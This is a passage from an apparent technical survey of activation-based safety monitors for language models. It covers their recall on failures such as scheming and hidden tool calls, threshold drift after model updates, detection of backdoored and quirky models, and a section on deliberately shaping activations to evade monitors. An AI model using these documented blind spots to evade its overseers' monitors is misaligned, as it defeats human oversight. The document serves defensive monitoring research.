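| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven held-out failures alone, they are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%.

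Mahalanobis distance helped with every failure, but most of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming. It still missed more than 90% of the cases involving tools or insecure code. Adding perplexity raised the average slightly but lowered recall on the three failures involving tools or insecure code. Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few odd tokens in a function call hardly affect it. A builder who looked only at the average would choose the combination, even though it is worse at catching hidden tool calls.

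Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall in all six models that Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. The gain also depended on the threshold. For Gemma 2 9B it was about 12 points at a 2% false positive rate, but only about 1 point at 0.5%. (These come from a separate table whose figures at 1% differ slightly from the main results, so they are approximate.)

Training the guard model on more kinds of failure is an alternative to anomaly detection. Feng and colleagues held out each of the seven failures in turn, added the other six to the training data, and tested on the one held out. For Gemma 2 9B, recall on the held-out failure rose to an average of 51.8%, a larger improvement than either anomaly detector gave. Part of the improvement came from similarities between the failures, since two of them involve tools.

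To separate that effect from the benefit of variety, they also trained six guard models with one extra failure each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. The single model with all six failures did much better than the six combined on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). On the other five it was at most 2.3 points better, and on jailbreaks it was 7 points worse. The comparison somewhat favours the six models, because combining them also adds up their false alarms. Neither approach solved insecure code, where recall was only 1.9% with the more varied training.

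### Unusual but harmless inputs

An anomaly detector can correctly identify an input as unusual and still raise a false alarm. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting unsafe outputs. Feng and colleagues tested this on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

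The 1% false positive rate doesn't reflect this, because it applies only to traffic that resembles the training data. If 2% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, its overall false positive rate would be about 3% instead of 1%, and two thirds of the false alarms would be in those conversations.

After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for fitting the Mahalanobis detector, it flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili test set. Average recall stayed at 44.8%. It may seem odd that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but the covariance matrix is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose that Swahili moves an activation d standard deviations along one direction, and that the builder adds k such examples to n ordinary ones. The variance along that direction grows by a factor of about 1 + kd²/n, so the direction's contribution to the squared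 distance falls from d² to

d² / (1 + kd²/n)

With n = 40,000, k = 20 and d = 100, the contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,670. It can't exceed n/k, which is 2,000 here, however large d is.

This repair can create a blind spot. The detector now gives less weight to every deviation along that direction, including those of harmful requests in Swahili. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged average recall is no evidence that the monitor would catch them. A builder who adds harmless examples of an unfamiliar kind should also test the monitor on harmful examples of the same kind.

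Harmless data can also reveal what a probe responds to. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots and operates websites. In some screenshots they had placed a banner with malicious instructions. The probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the malicious text with other content, keeping the banner's position and shape, and tested how well the same probe could tell the two versions apart:

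| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malicious banner and clean screenshot | 0.998 |
| Malicious banner and gibberish banner | 0.489 |
| Malicious banner and harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Malicious banner and coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't separate malicious instructions from gibberish, so its near-perfect score probably came mostly from detecting text in a banner. It was somewhat better at separating malicious instructions from harmless ones, but with only 20 test cases of each kind and five different harmless instructions, it is hard to tell how much of that difference reflects what the instructions mean.

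The same study placed malicious instructions in web page code and in tool output. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 for web page code and 0.771 for tool output, while a classifier that used only the step number, the task's length and the prompt's length reached 1.000. The classifier scored this high because one of its inputs was the difference in length between each prompt and its clean copy, and every attack made the prompt longer. It would be useless in practice, since an operator never has a clean copy, but it shows that a monitor can pass the test without detecting malice.

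### Differences that never reach the distance

If a model gives two inputs the same activation, no distance measure can tell them apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes anomaly detection partly for this reason. A detector that compares features can find inputs with atypical features, but an input from a very different source may still have typical ones. The paper adds that only a few feature dimensions help distinguish unfamiliar inputs, and that a model usually can't identify those dimensions without examples of such inputs.

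A guard model may be especially prone to this, because it is trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. In the extreme case, its last layer would keep only a single number for how unsafe a conversation looks. If a lie about a failed function call looked safe by that number, it would be at the centre of normal use, whichever distance measure the builder chose.

Feng and colleagues found signs of such a collapse in their guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B. They plotted 200 conversations from each test set along the activations' top principal components. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses did too, and Mahalanobis distance produced the smallest proportional gains in recall on them. The tool failures and insecure code lay further from the line and had the largest proportional gains.

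Proportions are misleading here, though, because the guard model alone caught almost none of the failures far from the line. In percentage points the order is different:

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sycophancy | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 |
| Controlling | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 |
| Hidden tool calls | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
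| Insecure code | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

So a failure wasn't easy to catch just because it was away from the line. A plot of the top principal components also omits the low-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. The plot is suggestive, but it isn't enough to establish which differences the model has discarded.

In Gemma 2 9B, the combined monitor did worse when its detector used activations from the original model, which might retain useful distinctions that fine-tuning removes. With Mahalanobis distance on last-token activations, average recall was 39.4% using the original model and 44.8% using the guard model. Fine-tuning had evidently made some failures easier to detect, even if it hid others. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens, instead of using only the last, gave 39.3%. Choosing the wrong activations could therefore remove nearly all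 of the 6-point gain from adding the detector, with no change to the distance measure.

### Quirky models

In a benchmark like MOOD, the harmful conversations differ from the safe ones in many ways. Quirky models offer a more controlled test, because researchers train them to misbehave on a known cue. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. The flawed rule sometimes gives the right answer, but the model still reaches it in an abnormal way.

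The research group EleutherAI fitted a detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The detector used probes at every layer that predicted the model's answer, and took the Mahalanobis distance of their combined outputs. The group reports an average AUROC of 0.95.

A detector could pass that test just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each name with a group of 16. The reference set used four names from Alice's group, and the test used twelve other names from each group. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and on many tasks it fell sharply. The average AUROC with varied names was 0.816.

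Johnston and colleagues then ran a range of detectors on Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROCs for each task, averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
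| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic in both models, but on the other tasks they were close to chance in Llama. This was partly because Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, and detection still failed there. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and has given the work lower priority.

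The answers in the science task were also badly unbalanced. More than 99% of the easy questions in the reference set had the answer "true", while more than 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". Normal test questions therefore differed from the reference set for reasons unrelated to Bob, which could easily hide any difference related to Bob and makes a poor result hard to interpret. Such an imbalance doesn't guarantee a poor result, since detectors averaged 0.909 in Mistral on the population task, which was equally unbalanced.

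### How much the distance matters

In the quirky models, changing the distance often made little difference. Johnston and colleagues compared how well detectors performed across tasks and layers. The performance of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor, which measures whether an activation has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. The correlation was 0.99 with a detector that counts the sparse autoencoder features active on the new input but never on the reference set.

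They also tried a normalising flow, a network that transforms activations reversibly so that they follow a simple distribution. On Llama, the average AUROCs were similar for every combination except the last:

| Features | Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | 0.737 |
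| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Density under the flow's own distribution | 0.581 |

One ratio computed from the activations predicted the detectors' performance well. It is the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups of names, divided by the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing it requires labels, so a builder can use it to explain a failed test but not to predict how the monitor will handle unknown harm.

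Changing the features could have a large effect. On the implication task in Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations combined across layers, but 0.957 when Johnston and colleagues applied it to estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. The choice of layer also mattered on that task, where Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.549 across layers but reached 0.726 at layer 25. The useful layers can also differ between models. Min and colleagues found the signal from backdoors in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2.

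These results support the idea that the distance is secondary, but a correlation between two detectors' performance is weaker evidence than it seems. If one detector scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks and another scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their correlation is 1, even though the second scores 0.2 higher on every task. The tasks here also range from nearly impossible to trivial for both detectors, which raises the correlation. Even detectors with the same AUROC can miss different examples.

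The last two rows of the table are a counterexample from the same study. Both measures use the flow's output. On subtraction, the one that fits a new mean and covariance to the reference set had an average AUROC of 0.998, while the one that keeps the distribution from the flow's original training had 0.507. The flow was trained on Llama as it was before the quirky training, and EleutherAI suggests that the quirky training or the prompts had shifted the activations.

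The choice of distance also made a large difference in two comparisons from earlier sections, one between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in a single test in *Trust The Typical*, and the other between normalised and raw activations in the image models in *Mahalanobis++*.

In all of these cases, the weaker measure's scales didn't fit the data. Once a builder has fixed the scales, switching to another general-purpose distance probably helps less than choosing a better layer or better features. Balachandran's document tests fit this pattern, since Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours never differed by more than 0.013 in AUROC on the same embeddings when four different classes were properly held out.

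Knowing the direction of the harm can still improve detection substantially. Balachandran also described each document by 77 numbers, most of which measure how its embedding changes when parts of the classifier are switched off. On those numbers, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.96 to 0.99. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on how many standard deviations the unfamiliar class is from the normal mean, not on its direction.

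Even unlabelled examples of the behaviour can supply some of that information. One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors used the whole test set, without labels, to find the direction in which the test activations varied most compared with the reference set, and gave that direction extra weight. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.936, compared with 0.816 for plain Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of activations. The method can't work on the first harmful request, so it suits a builder who reviews collected traffic.

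A builder choosing between two measures should therefore compare more than their AUROCs. Running both on the same activations and counting the harmful examples that only one catches would show whether they share a blind spot.

### From a good AUROC to a valid alarm

A monitor can pass all of these tests on AUROC and still be unusable. For example, the harmful cases may not score above the highest-scoring normal ones, as the first section explains. Gao separates this problem from having too little normal data to set the threshold, and from having normal data that differs from the traffic the monitor later processes.

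The amount of data needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal tasks. For the true false positive rate to be above α, all m tasks must have scored in the lower part of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than α, the builder needs

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

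For a 5% rate this takes 59 tasks, since 0.95^59 is 0.048. For a 1% rate it takes 299. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold set with so few tasks may be too high to catch much. Ten attempts at the same task count as one because they aren't independent.

One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates business software, had only 23 independent normal tasks for setting the threshold. Even a 10% false positive rate requires 29. Gao had decided in advance that the monitor would raise no alarms in that situation. The resulting false positive rate of zero doesn't show that the monitor works well, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also catches nothing.

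Having enough data didn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate either. In the test with instructions planted in tool outputs, Gao used 100 normal cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 10%. On new tasks, the main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 normal cases (18.7%). If the new tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets of tasks almost certainly differed.

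False alarms can also cluster in one part of the traffic. At the 5% threshold, a comparison monitor that read only text and metadata flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

Choosing between monitors by AUROC can favour the one that performs worse at the threshold in use. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts when a model will refuse a request, this time concentrating on low false positive rates. Its test AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% false positive rate lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so it isn't a dependable way to train monitors.

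When a task involves several checks, the builder should set the threshold using the highest score from each normal task, not the scores of single checks. If each of ten checks has a 5% false positive rate, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how often the false alarms coincide. Using the highest score accounts for this overlap, so the builder doesn't have to estimate it. The builder then needs a second set of normal tasks, from later traffic if possible, to measure the threshold's actual false positive rate.

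## When the activations themselves change

The tests in the previous section assume that the model has not changed since the builder fitted the monitor. But developers often update their models, which shifts the activations without changing the monitor's centre, covariance matrix, direction or threshold. Someone may also alter the activations on purpose to hide harmful behaviour.

### What an update does to each measure

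Refitting can protect a detector from a rotation or a rescaling, as an earlier section showed. A frozen detector has less protection because its reference point stays fixed when the activations move. For the three-coordinate model from that section, the table shows the share of normal activations that each measure would flag after three small changes, at thresholds that flagged 5% beforehand. The probe uses only the second coordinate.

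| Change to every activation | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third coordinate rises by 0.5 | 5% | 6% | 99% | 5% |
| All coordinates grow by 10% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| First two coordinates rotate by 5 degrees | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shifting every activation by t raises the average squared Euclidean distance by |t|², raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance by tᵀΣ⁻¹t, and changes every probe score by w·t. The third coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 along it adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance and almost nothing to the other scores.

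The 5-degree rotation has such a large effect because the first coordinate averages 100. It adds 100 × sin 5°, or about 8.7, to the second coordinate, which normally varies by about 1. Rotating the other way would lower every probe score by about 8.7, and the probe would flag nothing.

The rotation hardly changes the probe's ranking, though. If harmful activations are 5 higher in the second coordinate, the AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.996. A builder who checked only the AUROC after this update would miss that the monitor flags all normal traffic.

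### How often probes go out of date

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. With six layers and five training runs for each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations, which Duan calls cells.

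Some of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Cells | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
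| LoRA, matrices kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, matrices merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusals. Large drops were rare for the refusal probes even though one of the LoRA updates trained the model's refusals directly, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break its monitor. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

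The updates had mostly moved the useful information instead of erasing it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, the new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

That allows repair without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ towards the old one. The frozen probe then scores Ax′. In a targeted test of 216 cells, realignment repaired all 111 that needed it.

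A repair counted as a success if it regained half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. Typical results were much better. The probes for harmful requests recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. The study covers only two models, and its success criterion doesn't involve a decision threshold.

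### Thresholds fail sooner than rankings

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the base version of Mistral-7B was updated to its chat version, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Under Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date.

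An update from one version of Mistral's chat model to another had the opposite effect. The false positive rate fell by more than 90%, but recall dropped from 74% to 37%. An operator might welcome the fall in false alarms without noticing that the monitor now caught only half as much as before.

Much of this drift is a change in the mean and spread of the scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores of harmless prompts to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. This predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Matching only the mean did so in 73%.

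Realignment often failed to restore the false positive rate. The rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests with an unrestricted linear map, and in 13 of them with a map restricted to rotations. Small errors in a map matter a great deal at a 1% threshold because that threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts.

A simpler repair worked better. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and used their scores to reset the threshold, which brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost recall. After Mistral's base-to-chat update, recall at the new threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before.

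The stored prompts also have to resemble the monitored traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, and the same threshold flagged about 30% of the harmless prompts in another.

All of these experiments used linear probes. A Mahalanobis detector needs only normal data, so its builder can run the reference set through the updated model and fit a new mean and covariance matrix, without labels or a map. But if the update made the model misbehave on some of the reference prompts, refitting adds that misbehaviour to the data the detector treats as normal.

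### Relative representations

Another approach is to describe an activation by its position among a fixed set of examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector g(x) and measure its angle to the vector of each anchor a_i:

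r_i = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (|g(x)||g(a_i)|) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models' vectors differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling, their lists are identical, so a probe trained on one model's lists works on the other's. Like cosine distance, the angles don't depend on the length of the joined vector, but they do depend on where the origin is. Layers with long activations also dominate the joined vector.

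The table compares the AUROC of probes trained on the monitored model with that of probes transferred from another model. Bakker and Louizos chose each transferred probe by how well it worked on the other source models, without using labels from the monitored model.

| Task | Same model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
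| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |

The losses were larger at a threshold. On the maths task, recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

Some transfers failed completely. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The transferred maths probes had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on the model itself. For unsafe answers on BeaverTails, transferred probes reached only 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS, but these models gave so few unsafe answers that the figures are very uncertain. A builder can't detect such failures without some labelled examples from the new model, which the method was meant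 to make unnecessary.

The method did better on updates to a single model. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals, ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098 AUROC, while probes on the angles lost between 0.001 and 0.042. The angle probes used anchor vectors from the old model, and recomputing the anchors with the updated model often made the results worse, so the smaller losses can't be explained by activations and anchors moving together. Joining several layers probably matters more, because angle probes at single layers lost more than ordinary probes in most of the tests on the larger Qwen model.

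Across six models, Alpman and Altun compared relative representations with a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. The rotation gave an AUROC about 0.11 higher with logistic regression and 0.19 higher with difference-of-means probes. More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences more closely but transferred probes less well, because they shrank the directions in which ordinary sentences vary little, and those directions held part of the signal.

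The type of probe also affected transfer. On TruthfulQA, a difference-of-means probe had a transferred AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.602 for a probe using an almost unregularised inverse covariance matrix. On the models where Alpman and Altun had trained them, the two probes scored nearly the same, at 0.873 and 0.853. Low-variance directions correspond poorly between models, and the inverse covariance gives them the most weight. Mahalanobis distance also weights these directions most, so a Mahalanobis detector would probably transfer badly too.

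Averaging the probes from several source models closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on three of the four main tasks. But Alpman and Altun recommend retraining on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are available, since that takes few resources.

### Deliberate disguise

Someone with enough influence over a model or its inputs can shape activations so that harmful behaviour scores as normal. No choice of distance rules this out. A score reduces thousands of numbers to one, so many different activations get the same score, as earlier sections showed for linear probes and Mahalanobis distance. Adding more scores helps only a little, because each one typically removes one dimension in which an activation can change without affecting the scores. With 4,096 coordinates, a hundred scores would leave about 3,996 such dimensions.

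Some monitors may still be hard to defeat, because the model may be unable to produce most of those activations, and most of the ones it can produce may not lead to harm. But a defender can't establish either point by measuring accuracy on a test set.

Recall and AUROC are averages over the examples that the builder collected. If a monitor catches 9,900 of 10,000 harmful test cases, its 99% recall predicts its performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. An opponent can repeat the kind of case that the monitor misses, and recall on that opponent's requests could then be zero. The earlier calculation of how many normal tasks are needed to set a threshold has the same limitation, because it assumes that the tasks are drawn at random.

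### Comparing responses to small changes in the model

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a detector that doesn't measure distances between activations. It tests whether the model handles a new input by the same internal mechanism as inputs that the defender already trusts:

1. Record the model's answer to each test input and each trusted input.
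2. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them near their original values and keeping the model accurate on trusted data.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every recorded answer, which is higher when the altered model finds that answer less likely. A thousand changes give a list of a thousand losses for each input.
4. Correlate the test input's list with those of the trusted inputs, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

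If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it raises both losses together. For small changes, the covariance between two lists is approximately

g₁ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves, and β and γ control how far the weights stray. The form resembles the dot product behind Mahalanobis distance, with curvature in place of covariance and γ acting as a ridge. But the vectors describe how an answer depends on the weights, and two inputs with similar activations can differ in that.

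Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors. In the table, "disguised" means that the model's training had made the backdoor hard to see in its activations.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length one | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
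| Gemma 2 2B, fact about the user | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

Across all eight tests, including those on models at earlier stages of training, the new method's AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000. Scaling activations to length one also improved Mahalanobis distance in every test, which is some evidence that the gains in image models carry over to language models.

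These impressive results come from artificial backdoors, in which every triggered answer was the same short hostile phrase. Because the method measures losses on the answers, it may have separated inputs partly by the wording of the answers rather than by the mechanism that produced them. In a further experiment on the quirky models described earlier, the lists of losses separated inputs by both wording and mechanism. The disguise was also designed to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would handle a disguise designed to evade functional attribution. On photographs that were merely unfamiliar, the method sometimes did worse than nearest neighbours.

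It also needs trusted data on which the model's mechanism, and not just its answer, must be normal. The language model tests used about 4,400 trusted examples. In an image model, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted comparison examples contained the backdoor's trigger.

The main obstacle is computing time. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Checking 100,000 inputs a day at 26 seconds each would take about 30 H100s running continuously. An image model needed only about 250 weight changes for stable results, so a faster version may be possible.

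### When combining signals helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of harmful cases, and the monitor raises an alarm if either one does. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of r, it misses

0.04 + 0.16r

which is 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and the full 20% at a correlation of 1. The pair's false positive rate can be up to twice that of one detector, so with strongly correlated misses the operator may get more false alarms for little extra recall.

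Two detectors that read the same activations are likely to fail together. An update to the model changes the inputs of both at once, and neither can recover a distinction that the activations don't contain. Probes that share training data can also learn the same shortcut. A guard model that reads the text fails for partly different reasons, which may be why Kramár and colleagues got lower errors by combining a probe with a language model. Functional attribution may add an even more independent signal, but Keenan and colleagues leave measuring that independence to future work.

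Keenan and colleagues' method is slow, so they suggest first using a faster activation monitor with a low threshold and checking only what it flags. This reduces false alarms, but it can't recover a case that the first monitor misses. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.953 has to send about 14% of normal traffic to the second detector to catch 90% of harmful cases. With an AUROC of 0.554, as Mahalanobis distance had for the trigger based on a fact about the user, it has to send 86%, so it saves little computation in the cases where the second detector is most needed.

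An operator can look for such cases by sending the slow detector a random sample of the traffic the first stage cleared. At 26 seconds per conversation, a daily sample of 1,000 would take one processor about seven hours. But if only one cleared conversation in a thousand is harmful, each sample would contain about one harmful case, so estimating the first stage's miss rate would take weeks.
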